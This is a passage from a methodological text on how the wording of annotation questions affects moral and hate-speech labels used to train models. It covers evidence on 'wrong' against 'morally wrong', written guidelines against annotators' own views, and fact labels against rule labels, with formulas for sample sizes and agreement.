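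The nearest evidence comes from *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010), in which 740 adults in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, read 15 short stories about morally ambiguous acts. After each story, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). For a random half of participants, the statements included the word "morally" before the adjective.

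The adverb "morally" made little difference overall, with an average rating of 5.57 when it was included and 5.76 when it was not. It made more difference in a pair of stories about someone with disgusting eating habits. The average was 2.31 with "morally" and 2.66 without it when the person ate in private, and 4.44 with it and 5.52 without it when the person ate in public. O'Hara and colleagues write that the wording effects they found did not cross the midpoint of the scale. That is true of the average of the two eating stories but not of the public one, which was rated mildly unacceptable without the adverb and mildly acceptable with it.

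A plausible explanation is that people call bad manners "wrong" as well as immoral acts, and that adding "morally" leads them to set their disgust aside. Moral datasets contain many sentences of this kind, about hygiene, dress or noise. A designer who wants moral verdicts on them should ask whether the act is "morally wrong" and offer the answer "not a moral matter", so that annotators who are merely disgusted don't have to choose between condemning and approving.

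### When "wrong" means "not accepted here"

Some annotators may read "Was it wrong?" as "Do people here accept it?". They answer sincerely, but they are answering something close to the majority question, so their labels have that question's weaknesses.

How common this reading is depends partly on whether ordinary people think moral questions have objective answers. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave participants statements about facts, morality, social conventions and taste. They told participants that another person disagreed, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither of them was. Participants treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones, and as more objective than statements about conventions or tastes. Their answers varied a good deal between moral issues, and they treated contested issues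 such as abortion as less objective.

Later researchers have disputed how much this shows. People may choose "neither of us need be mistaken" for reasons unrelated to the nature of morality, such as thinking that the other person may have imagined different circumstances. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) also found that the answer depends on who disagrees. Participants mostly said that one side must be wrong when both people came from their own culture. They were less inclined to say so when one came from a very different culture, and even less when one was an extraterrestrial with alien values. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2020) redesigned the measures to deal with such problems and found that participants leaned away from objectivism and that their views varied from statement to statement.

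So a researcher shouldn't assume that a pool shares one understanding of the rightness question, or that one annotator understands it the same way throughout a batch. How much this matters depends on how far private opinion and perceived opinion differ. Take the earlier case in which 60 of 100 annotators privately judge an act wrong but only 25 think that most people would call it wrong. If a share *r* of the annotators read "wrong" as "not accepted here", and they are otherwise like the rest, the soft label is

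$$0.60(1 - r) + 0.25r.$$

The share of "wrong" labels falls below 0.5 once *r* exceeds about 0.29, and the majority label changes to "not wrong" although nobody's moral opinion has changed. When private and perceived opinion coincide, the misreading has no effect.

Adding a sentence such as "Give your own judgement, even if people around you would disagree" to the instruction can make annotators less likely to misread the question as one about local norms. Annotators who think that morality consists of local norms will still answer about norms, whatever the wording, because they believe that is what the question means.

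### Wrong, forbidden, blameworthy

Designers often treat moral adjectives as interchangeable. O'Hara and colleagues tested this by assigning each participant one of four adjectives for all 15 stories. The table gives the average ratings, where higher numbers mean stronger condemnation.

| Stories | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
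| Victimless acts (incest, cannibalism, sex with an animal) | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Disgusting eating | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

The largest overall gap was 0.36 points, and the choice of adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings. O'Hara and colleagues found no effect of wording for stories about deceit, moral luck, or harm compared with offence. They conclude that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different adjectives.

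For psychologists who compare averages, that seems fair. A dataset of yes/no labels is more sensitive, because a small shift in ratings can change some annotators' answers. Suppose the ratings of a contested act centre on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 2.7, which is typical of the contested stories in this experiment. A shift of 0.36 raises the share of annotators who condemn the act from 50% to about 55%. With five annotators per example, the chance that the majority label is "wrong" rises from 50% to about 60%. Acts that nearly everyone condemns or accepts would keep their labels.

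The experiment may also understate the differences. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that having each participant judge so many kinds of case, with the topics always in the same order, may have biased the results towards no effect. Each participant also saw only one adjective, so nothing prompted them to think about how "wrong" differs from "forbidden".

The same annotator can judge an act differently when asked whether it is wrong, impermissible or blameworthy. A healthy man who keeps his seat while a tired stranger stands may be acting badly, but few people would say that morality forbids it. Philosophers call acts that are bad but permissible suberogatory. An annotator who sees the man's act this way answers yes to both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it permissible?", so a researcher who treats "not permissible" as a synonym for "wrong" will record opposite labels from a consistent annotator.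 "Permissible" also brings the law to mind. Because adultery is legal in many countries, some people who think it wrong might hesitate to call it impermissible. "Blameworthy" directs attention to the person, who may have done the wrong thing by honest mistake.

In the same data, the order of the stories affected ratings much more than the choice of adjective did. Three of the stories were versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save several people from a runaway train at the cost of one life. Participants who first read the version in which someone diverts the train onto a side track gave the three stories an average of 3.73. Those who first read the version in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge gave them 4.90. Showing every annotator the examples in the same order is therefore a bigger problem than the choice between "wrong" and "inappropriate".

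### Judging an act and choosing it

Researchers sometimes ask what an annotator would do, assuming that people would do what they think is right. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* (Tassy, Oullier and colleagues, 2013) tested this assumption on 240 students. Each read 15 dilemmas in which harming a few people would benefit a larger number, and answered yes or no to two questions in turn, "Is it acceptable to…?" and "Would you…?"

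On average, the probability of a yes was 0.43 when students were asked whether an action was acceptable and 0.51 when they were asked whether they would do it, so some students said they would do things they had just called unacceptable. The two questions gave identical results on nine control problems with no moral content, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from a general habit of saying yes to "Would you…?".

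When the victim was a stranger, the probability was higher for "would you" (0.58) than for "acceptable" (0.50). When the victim was a parent, sibling or child, it was lower for "would you" (0.30) than for "acceptable" (0.38). The relationship affected both answers, but it affected the "would you" answer more. A label based on "Would you…?" therefore mixes the annotator's moral view with her loyalties and her guess about whether she could go through with the act.

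Two other studies also suggest that answers about what is right depend less than answers about choice on who is in the pool and how realistic the example is. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, which tested 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say that they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but the traits didn't predict what they called acceptable. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* found that participants in a triage dilemma chose to sacrifice someone more often when the action was plausible, but it found no such effect on their moral judgements. Finding no effect in a sample of 102 is weak evidence that there is none.

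### "Normal" and "reasonable"

Some instructions avoid the word "wrong" and ask whether a behaviour is normal, or whether a reasonable person would object to it. "Normal" and "reasonable" sound less moralistic, but people use them to mean a mixture of what is usual and what is good.

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 Mechanical Turk workers about 20 everyday quantities. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. For hours of television a day, the mean answers were 4.00 for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. For the percentage of students who cheat on an exam, they were 34.6, 3.5 and 16.0. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. Bear and Knobe had picked quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, as the test required.

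To test whether ideals cause the shift, they invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people 100 pictures of stagnars of various lengths, each with a grade for how well it worked for hunting. Participants then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar or, in a control group, an average one. The "normal" stagnar shifted towards the best-graded length, but the "average" one did not, so participants hadn't simply misremembered the lengths.

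People use "reasonable" similarly. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) gave new participants the same 20 quantities, and the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the quantities. He then tested 13 quantities of the kind courts deal with. People put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks and the ideal at 7, and judged a delay of 10 weeks legally reasonable.

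The relative influence of the average and the ideal varies. For the everyday quantities, they predicted the reasonable amount about equally well. For the 13 legal quantities, when participants judged what was simply "reasonable", the ideal was the main predictor and the average added little. A designer therefore can't correct for their influence by subtracting a known amount of either.

Not everyone accepts that the word is a mixture. Baumgartner and Kneer (2025), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, used machine-learning models to classify how ordinary people use the word in a large collection of text. The models classed it as evaluative, meaning that speakers mainly use it to approve of something. This is partly compatible with the mixture finding, because a speaker can approve of a ten-week delay while letting the usual delay influence what she will approve. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues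 (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, challenge the common legal view that the word is merely vague, and argue that its ordinary meaning has a core that different languages and cultures share.

The question "Would a reasonable person object?" requires the annotator to imagine someone else's judgment. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied how people imagine a reasonable person. Participants read 11 fictional legal cases, each with 15 facts about the defendant, and picked the facts that would also be true of a reasonable person in the same situation. They picked 59% of the facts and were more likely to pick those that seemed more normal. A separate group, asked which facts would *not* be true of a reasonable person, picked only 6%, nearly all of them things the defendant had done. People apparently start from the defendant and remove the odd behaviour.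 An annotator judging a sentence about a joke at a building site may imagine a reasonable builder, and what she thinks builders are normally like will affect her answer.

A simple model shows what the mixture does to labels. Let *u* be the share of people who would in fact object to the joke, *v* the share who would object if everyone reacted as they should, and *w* the weight an annotator gives to the ideal. She answers yes if

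$$(1 - w)u + wv > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If 30% of people would object and she thinks everybody should, she answers yes when *w* is above about 0.29. Two annotators who agree on how people react and how they ought to react can therefore give opposite labels because they understand the word differently. If only 5% would object, the threshold rises to about 0.47. Some annotators now answer no because fewer people mind such jokes, even though their own values are the same. A model trained on these labels will be lenient about bad behaviour wherever it is common.

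ETHICS also relies on the word "reasonable", which mixes what people would object to with what they should object to. A designer who wants to avoid this can ask annotators two questions, "Would most people object?" and "Should they?", and record the answers separately.

### When to ask the rightness question

The rightness question is most useful when a researcher suspects that the majority is mistaken and wants the labels to show dissent. In the earlier example, 30% of people in the town privately think it wrong to beat schoolchildren, but few expect most others to agree. A majority question therefore gives a soft label near 0, while the rightness question gives 0.30. A model trained on soft labels from the rightness question can at least learn that people disagree.

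Majority votes and consensus filters remove most of this advantage. With five annotators, the majority label for the beating is "wrong" only 16% of the time, and "wrong" makes up less than 6% of the labels that pass a filter requiring at least four of the five to agree. Researchers who ask what is right in order to capture dissent therefore need to keep every individual answer.

The question also suits a model whose users want advice about what to do rather than a forecast of how others will react. For the change case, it could be worded: "In your own judgement, was it morally wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money? Answer for yourself, even if most people or the law would disagree." Asking for a one-line reason adds to the cost of annotation, but it lets the researcher see which annotators were thinking about shop rules or public opinion and which overlooked the word "knowingly".

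A well-worded question can't elicit beliefs that annotators don't have. If nobody in the pool objects to the beatings, the soft label is 0 whichever question the researcher asks. Weighting the answers by group doesn't help either if every group shares the mistake.

To get better answers, a researcher has to improve the beliefs behind them. She can tell annotators the relevant facts, for instance that the owner takes missing money out of the clerk's wages, give them time and opposing arguments, or recruit people who have had the act done to them. Each of these steps changes *B*, and she has to defend her choice of facts, arguments and people, since a different choice might have led to different answers. If she is already sure what the right answer is and wants the model to follow it, she can write down her standard and ask annotators to apply it instead of asking for their own verdicts.

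## Giving annotators a rule to apply or facts to report

When annotators apply a researcher's written standard, their own opinions of the act should not matter. Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts is the best-known test of whether annotators can set those opinions aside.

### One set of posts, three instructions

Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The first group answered the own-view question. The second judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and could open a page of detailed guidelines. The third answered the same criteria question but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, such as women, or its members for belonging to it. This third group was a control, which made it possible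 to tell whether a difference between the other two came from the question or from the guidelines.

| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it works for more than two annotators. If *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

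$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, so the observed 73.9% is only modestly higher. Chance agreement is that high when about 80% of all answers are the same. The figures for the other two groups imply that the more common answer made up about 80% of answers with the short definition and 83% with the guidelines. If the more common answer was the same in each group, the guidelines hardly changed how often annotators chose "hateful" and mainly led them to choose it for the same posts.

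Asking about "criteria" made no visible difference on its own. Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those in the own-view group did, and the two groups showed no systematic difference in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little instruction tend to apply their own views, which is easy to do with a word as open to interpretation as "abusive". So if a moral dataset's instructions consist of a question about "the criteria" and a one-sentence definition, its labels probably record annotators' own opinions, even if its documentation describes them differently.

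The kappa of 0.20 would probably have been higher on ordinary posts. The team picked only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, and recruited ten men and ten women for each group, expecting this to increase disagreement. This selection makes the 0.78 more impressive, because the guidelines produced agreement on hard cases. But the team tested only one set of guidelines, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the detailed definitions, the examples and the extra reading.

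Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, ran a smaller comparison on 400 tweets from the same corpus. Two annotators who answered "Is the tweet toxic or offensive?" reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, and two who applied written criteria reached 0.75. The result points the same way, but it is weak evidence because both annotators in the second pair were linguistics students trained in the criteria, while the first pair was a linguistics student and a marketing student.

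### What agreement shows

A kappa of 0.78 shows that annotators read a rule the same way, but the rule could still be a bad one. If the shop rule in the change case were "money handed over by mistake belongs to the customer", annotators would agree just as readily on the opposite label.

Under Hou's criteria, a tweet is toxic if and only if it is at least mildly aggressive and explicitly aimed at other people. Annotators score aggression with a table in which a slur or vulgar word counts one point and an emphatic word such as "must" counts half a point. Someone who thinks that an ironic remark can be toxic without naming its target would reject these criteria. The pair who applied them agreed well with each other, but their kappa with the pair who judged freely was between 0.29 and 0.40, lower than the agreement within either pair. Kappa measures agreement, so it can't show which pair was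 right about the tweets.

Agreement is even less informative when researchers train annotators until they agree. For *HateDay* (2024), a hate-speech dataset meant to represent one day on Twitter, annotators following extensive guidelines labelled practice sets of 100 posts until Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, reached 0.7. All three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, but the raw percentage would have been high anyway because most tweets on an ordinary day are not hateful. For *ParsHate* (2026), three annotators labelled 10,000 Persian tweets in a similar process, using detailed guidelines and resolving disagreements by majority vote and discussion. The team treated agreement as a quality target, which makes sense for a rule question as long as nobody mistakes the result for evidence about what people think.

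### The case for each paradigm

Röttger and colleagues argue that neither kind of instruction is better in general and that the choice depends on what the labels are for. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its policy gains little from its annotators' opinions. Disagreement over a rule question also points to a fault the company can correct, which disagreement over an own-view question does not, because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

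Own-view labels can show where people differ. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country comparison in which people disagreed strongly about how harmful sexually explicit language is, while people in every country considered support for mass murder very harmful. But they estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per example. One team they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples.

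For moral labels, the most important merit of a written rule may be that people can read it and object to specific clauses. A dataset of annotators' answers about whether acts are right also encodes moral views, but those views vary across annotators and nobody has written them down.

That benefit depends on the instructions being published. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of content guidelines, which the public learned about in March 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Academic researchers don't always publish their instructions either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated political-science studies and found that most had not published the codebooks their annotators used. The researchers had to construct a codebook for each study from the published article, with GPT-5.5 as a drafting aid.

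### What guidelines leave out

Even a published codebook may contain only part of the rule. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43. The independent coders may have been less careful, but more likely the original coders had settled many borderline cases in discussion and had not written down all of their decisions.

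Guideline writers also can't foresee every case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an example from the grading of Thai bar exam essays. The regulation allows up to 1 point for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 points for a correct answer with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify how to classify the reasoning when an answer omits a decisive citation. Three examiners agreed that one such answer reached the correct conclusion, but gave it 1, 7 and 8 points. All three had applied the regulation without any mistake that a colleague could point to.

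Annotators can also agree on a label while disagreeing about the reason. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had one pair of annotators label 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective, with 12 guidelines to consult. A second pair saw the guidelines but not the two categories. They recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers worked out the category afterwards. This pair chose different guidelines 115 times, but in 66 of these cases the resulting category was the same, so labels alone would have shown agreement.

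The first pair said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied more on their own criteria as the work went on. They may have absorbed the guidelines or drifted away from them, and we can't tell which from their labels. Recording the guideline takes longer, about 150 minutes per 100 sentences compared with 60. It also produced slightly lower agreement on the categories (alphas of 0.46 and 0.58 in the two batches, against 0.54 and 0.62), though differences of that size mean little with two annotators per method.

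Examples can mislead annotators too. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) cites research in which crowd workers writing training data copied recurring patterns from the examples in their instructions. A model trained on their work failed to generalise beyond those patterns. If every example of a broken promise in a moral guideline involves money, annotators may overlook broken promises that don't.

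The hardest part of writing guidelines is deciding whose beliefs go into them. Röttger and colleagues warn that the process can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, adds that the researchers' own frame of reference shapes the categories even when the guidelines discourage annotators from using theirs. Nobody has the authority to decide what is wrong in the way that a platform can decide what its policy prohibits, so a researcher who writes moral guidelines has to give reasons for them and should describe her labels as "wrong according to these guidelines".

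The choice of instruction also affects how to interpret a trained model's output. Suppose annotators applied the shop rule about returning extra change, and the model gives a probability of 0.7 that the customer broke it. If the text doesn't make clear whether the customer noticed the extra change, the remaining 0.3 reflects doubt about the facts, not people's views on whether the rule is fair.

### When a language model applies the guidelines

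Researchers increasingly give their guidelines to a language model instead of people, and written criteria seem to help. In Hou's comparison, GPT-4's kappa with the annotators who judged freely was 0.20 and 0.28. When it had the written criteria, its kappa with the annotators who used them was 0.53 and 0.61.

Higher agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a model is following the written definitions. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching each definition in a codebook to the wrong label. If the definition of a march stands next to the label "rally", a model that follows the definitions should label a march "rally". Mistral-7B, a small open model, did this for only 10.75% of reports about protests, and gave the label from the original codebook for 55.8%. For sentences from party platforms, with 49 categories, the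 figures were 3.2% and 30.3%. Fine-tuning on human labels made the models give the original label more often in all six combinations of model and dataset tested, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. It did not reliably make them follow the definitions more.

The swap is odd enough that a sensible person might also take it for a misprint. All the models were open ones with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. Still, they suggest that if a designer of moral labels defines "harm" narrowly, for instance as physical injury only, the model may go on using the word in its everyday sense. Mishra and colleagues found that labelled examples matching the new definitions made models much more likely to follow those definitions. As a simpler check, Tai and Li replace the category names with codes such as "L001" and see whether the labels change.

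Tai and Li also propose a way to tell whether the model or the guidelines are at fault when a model's label differs from the human one. A reviewer reads the document and the relevant codebook entry. If the entry clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model's label, the human label is suspect. If the entry is ambiguous, the researcher can clarify it. The remaining cases need a new substantive criterion rather than better wording. Tai and Li applied the procedure to two published codebooks and rewrote the ambiguous entries, which reduced the targeted errors on new documents. Many disagreements in a moral dataset would probably need a new criterion, because someone has to take a position before anyone can improve the wording.

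Language models can also make a gap in the guidelines harder to see. Three models gave scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 to the Thai exam answer that the examiners had scored 1, 7 and 8, and their near-agreement could suggest that the regulation determines the score. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger in legal interpretation. Whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park depends on what one thinks the ban is for, but a model may present one reading as if it were an empirical fact. Models also differ in strictness. In *Privacy Washing* (2026), three models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI checked the same pairs of statements in privacy policies and found contradictions in 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% of them.

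### Asking for facts and deriving the verdict

Strictness is a reason to ask annotators for facts rather than verdicts. If the rule depends only on the facts they report, applying it to those facts should give the same labels as asking for verdicts directly. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with four invented codes.

| Code | An item breaks the code if it has any of these features |
|---|---|
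| Clothing for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments in an online forum | Negative comments about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

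For each code, the team collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. All 3,373 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada. In the fact condition, participants did not see the code, and a yes to any of the three features counted as a breach. In the rule condition, different participants judged directly whether each item broke the code, then selected the features that justified their decision.

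For all four codes, the average share of participants whose answers amounted to a breach was higher in the fact condition, where people did not know they were looking for breaches. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Participants in the fact condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

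Because one feature is enough for a breach, small differences on each feature add up. Suppose each of three independent features gets a yes from 10% of the participants who know the rule and from 15% of those who don't. Then 27% of the first group and 39% of the second find at least one feature.

The team also tested whether each item received significantly different labels in the two conditions. This was true of 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and shares in between for the other two codes. The test used the usual 5% threshold, which could flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the figure for comments isn't evidence that particular comments changed. The figure for meals probably misses many real differences, because each condition had only 20 answers per item. For example, a meal that 12 of 20 people consider a breach in one condition and 8 of 20 in the other would not reach significance.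 The gap was largest where people disagreed. Among meals on which at least 20% of the answers in the fact condition went against the majority, 63% received significantly different labels.

The labels might have differed because participants in the rule condition knew more. "High skin exposure", for instance, may mean one thing for an office and another for an evening out. To test this, the team added a third condition in which people reported features but also learned the purpose, such as whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". Their labels still differed significantly from those in the rule condition for all four codes. The added context made no significant difference to the fact labels for meals and dogs, and for comments it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

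Two further checks ruled out simpler explanations. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict after the features instead of before.

### From the labels to the models

The team then trained models on each set of labels and tested them all on new items with labels from the rule condition. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the three image datasets and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Models trained on fact labels wrongly predicted a breach more often and were less accurate overall.

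To measure this loss, Balagopalan and colleagues made the rule-condition training data worse until the models lost as much accuracy as they had from the switch to fact labels. This took 20% to 40% added label noise, or the removal of 50% to 95% of the data. A team that trains a rule-enforcement model on cheap fact labels may therefore lose as much accuracy as if it had discarded at least half its data.

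A larger model didn't make up the difference. On the comments, training BERT instead of the smaller ALBERT on fact labels raised accuracy by 2.12%, while keeping ALBERT and switching to rule labels raised it by 5.54%. This comparison is less solid than the others, because the two gains were not significantly different on the most contested comments after correcting for multiple tests, and the ranking of BERT and ALBERT changed when training started from different random values.

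The point doesn't depend on these two models. If 60% of people report a forbidden feature in a meal but only 40% of those who read the code find a breach, a stronger model trained on the fact labels will predict closer to 0.6, when the target should be 0.4.

### Why people judge more leniently than they describe

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge a breach give the item the benefit of the doubt. A wrong description merely misstates the world, while a wrong accusation may harm someone. Write *r* for the probability, in an annotator's mind, that a dog counts as large, *a* for the cost of a false accusation and *m* for the cost of missing a breach. Reporting a breach has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*a* and staying silent has one of *rm*, so she should report it only if

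$$r > \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

If a false accusation and a missed breach are equally bad, an annotator needs to be more than 50% sure of a breach before reporting one. If a false accusation is twice as bad, she needs to be more than 67% sure. An annotator who is 60% sure that a dog is large would then answer yes to "Is the dog large?" and no to "Does the dog break the building's code?"

This would explain why the gap is largest for contested items, and why it doesn't matter whether annotators are asked if an item breaks the code or complies with it. It also predicts that the gap should shrink or reverse when a missed breach is worse than a false accusation, as it might be for threats of violence. Nobody seems to have tested this. Aparna Balagopalan, the lead author, told Adam Zewe of MIT News that the team had not explicitly tested why the difference arises (*Study: AI models fail to reproduce human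 judgements about rule violations*, 2023).

The experiment doesn't settle which labels are better. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the rule-condition labels as correct because they want models that reproduce human judgement. A defender of the fact question could reply that the code prohibits large dogs, so an annotator who sees that a dog is large but lets it pass has failed to apply the code. Balagopalan and colleagues answer that juries normally give a verdict without first reporting their factual findings. A classic experiment found that jurors convicted less often if they first had to estimate the probability that the defendant had committed the act. The disagreement is about whether leniency in doubtful cases is part of applying a rule well or a departure from it. A school that wants its dress code enforced as leniently as its teachers would enforce it needs rule labels, while an inspector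 counting how many meals contain fried food needs fact labels.

### Facts in moral datasets

The experiment provides limited evidence about moral annotation. All the participants came from one crowd platform, and the researchers planned a similar study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. The team selected items in which at least one feature could arguably be present, so a random sample might show a smaller gap. No direct replication seems to have been published. The codes were simple, and breaking an apartment building's rules about dogs isn't a moral wrong. Annotators might give more benefit of the doubt in moral cases, because condemning someone morally is a more serious accusation than finding too much sugar in a meal. They might also give none, since they are anonymous and risk nothing by condemning an invented customer.

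Balagopalan and colleagues also avoided features that depend on a person's state of mind, which are central to many moral judgements. In the change case, the verdict depends on whether the customer noticed the extra money. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a dataset in which annotators do label such features. They judge whether a character in a story acted intentionally and voluntarily, foresaw the outcome, could control it and had an obligation. Annotators also judge responsibility and blame directly, without seeing the feature labels, so the researchers can compare the blame the features would predict with the blame people assign. However, the researchers keep only the judgements on which annotators agree, which removes the doubtful cases where Balagopalan and colleagues found the largest gap.

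Fact questions need careful wording because many everyday descriptions already contain a moral judgment. For *NoRA* (2026), a dataset about how to act in situations filmed from a first-person view, annotators first listed 5 to 10 facts about each scene. They were told to avoid words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" if they could describe what was visible instead. They then linked the facts to reasons for acting. In the change case, "Did the customer cheat the clerk?" looks like a fact question but requires a moral judgment, whereas "Did she count the money before she left?" does not.

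The form of the rule also affects the errors in fact labels. Under all four of Balagopalan and colleagues' codes, any one feature is a breach, so an annotator who wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time finds a breach in about 14% of items that contain none. In the change case, "wrong" requires a yes to all three fact questions, so an annotator who wrongly answers no to each question 5% of the time misses about 14% of the real cases. A moral rule that requires several conditions together could therefore produce fact labels that are too lenient, even if people report each fact more readily than they would when judging whether the rule was broken.

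When a researcher derives the verdict from facts that annotators report, she supplies the moral view herself. Annotators who report that the customer noticed the money and kept it have not agreed that keeping it was wrong. That judgement comes from the formula she uses to derive the verdict, so she needs to publish and defend the formula as she would a written guideline. She should also ask a separate group of annotators for a direct verdict on some of the same cases, because the fact labels alone can't show where her formula and people's judgement differ.

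## Testing two wordings and combining the answers

A researcher who can't decide between two wordings can test both on a sample of cases before paying for the full dataset. Suppose she wants to compare the labels she gets from "Would most people say that the customer did something wrong?" and "Was it wrong of the customer to leave with the extra money?" She selects 200 cases, writes both questions for each, and randomly assigns each annotator to one wording.

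### What to hold fixed

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the wording is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance. This holds only if the groups are otherwise treated alike, with the same cases, answer options, pay, recruitment site and surrounding guidance, such as a reminder to assume ordinary circumstances. If one wording comes with more text, the researcher needs a control group like the one Röttger and colleagues used.

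Each annotator should see only one wording. Somebody who answers both questions about the same customer will notice the contrast, and may exaggerate it or give the same answer twice to look consistent. The researcher should also shuffle the cases separately for each annotator, because O'Hara and colleagues found order effects. She should record how many people start and finish under each wording, because if more people quit under one wording, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

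### A shift in verdicts or a change in disagreement

A new wording can change how often annotators condemn acts, how much they disagree, or both. Write η for the share of annotators who call a case wrong under one wording, and η̄ for the average of these shares over all cases. Two randomly chosen annotators disagree about a case with probability 2η(1 − η). Averaged over the cases, this becomes

$$D = 2\left[\bar\eta(1-\bar\eta) - \mathrm{Var}(\eta)\right],$$

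where Var(η) is the variance of the shares from case to case. Disagreement therefore falls when the average verdict moves away from one half. It also falls when the cases move apart, so that nearly everyone condemns some acts and nearly everyone accepts others.

Suppose that under one wording, half the annotators condemn each case. Under another, 90% condemn each case in one half of the set, and 10% condemn each case in the other half. The average verdict is 50% both times, but *D* drops from 0.50 to 0.18. Now suppose that a change of wording raises the share who condemn each case from 30% to 70%. The average verdict rises by 40 points, but *D* stays at 0.42. Detecting both kinds of change therefore requires comparing both the average verdict and *D*.

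For yes/no labels from many annotators, Fleiss' kappa is approximately Var(η) divided by η̄(1 − η̄), so reporting the average and kappa together covers both kinds of change. The agreement figures in Röttger and colleagues' experiment imply that the standard deviation of the shares was about 0.18 with the own-view question and 0.33 with the detailed guidelines, so the guidelines made the shares vary more from post to post. With few annotators, the researcher should estimate *D* by counting the pairs who disagree on each case, because putting the observed shares into 2η(1 − η) gives a figure that is a fifth too low with five annotators.

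To test whether the average shifted, a researcher can randomly reassign the annotators to the two wordings several thousand times and count how often the reshuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones. She has to move whole annotators rather than single labels, because a strict annotator is strict about many cases. If annotators' rates of answering "wrong" have a standard deviation of 15 points, 50 annotators per wording can reliably detect an average shift of about 8 points. Doubling the number of annotators would lower the detectable shift to about 6 points. Adding another 200 cases would barely lower it, because the annotators would still differ in strictness.

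### How many annotators each case needs

Detecting a change on a particular case takes more answers to that case. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares who call it wrong under the two wordings. A standard formula for the number of annotators per wording is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when there is no difference, the test finds one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a true difference of this size 80% of the time. For shares of 50% and 90%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 16.7, which rounds up to 17.

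| Shares calling the act wrong | Annotators per wording |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 |
| 60% and 25% | 28 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
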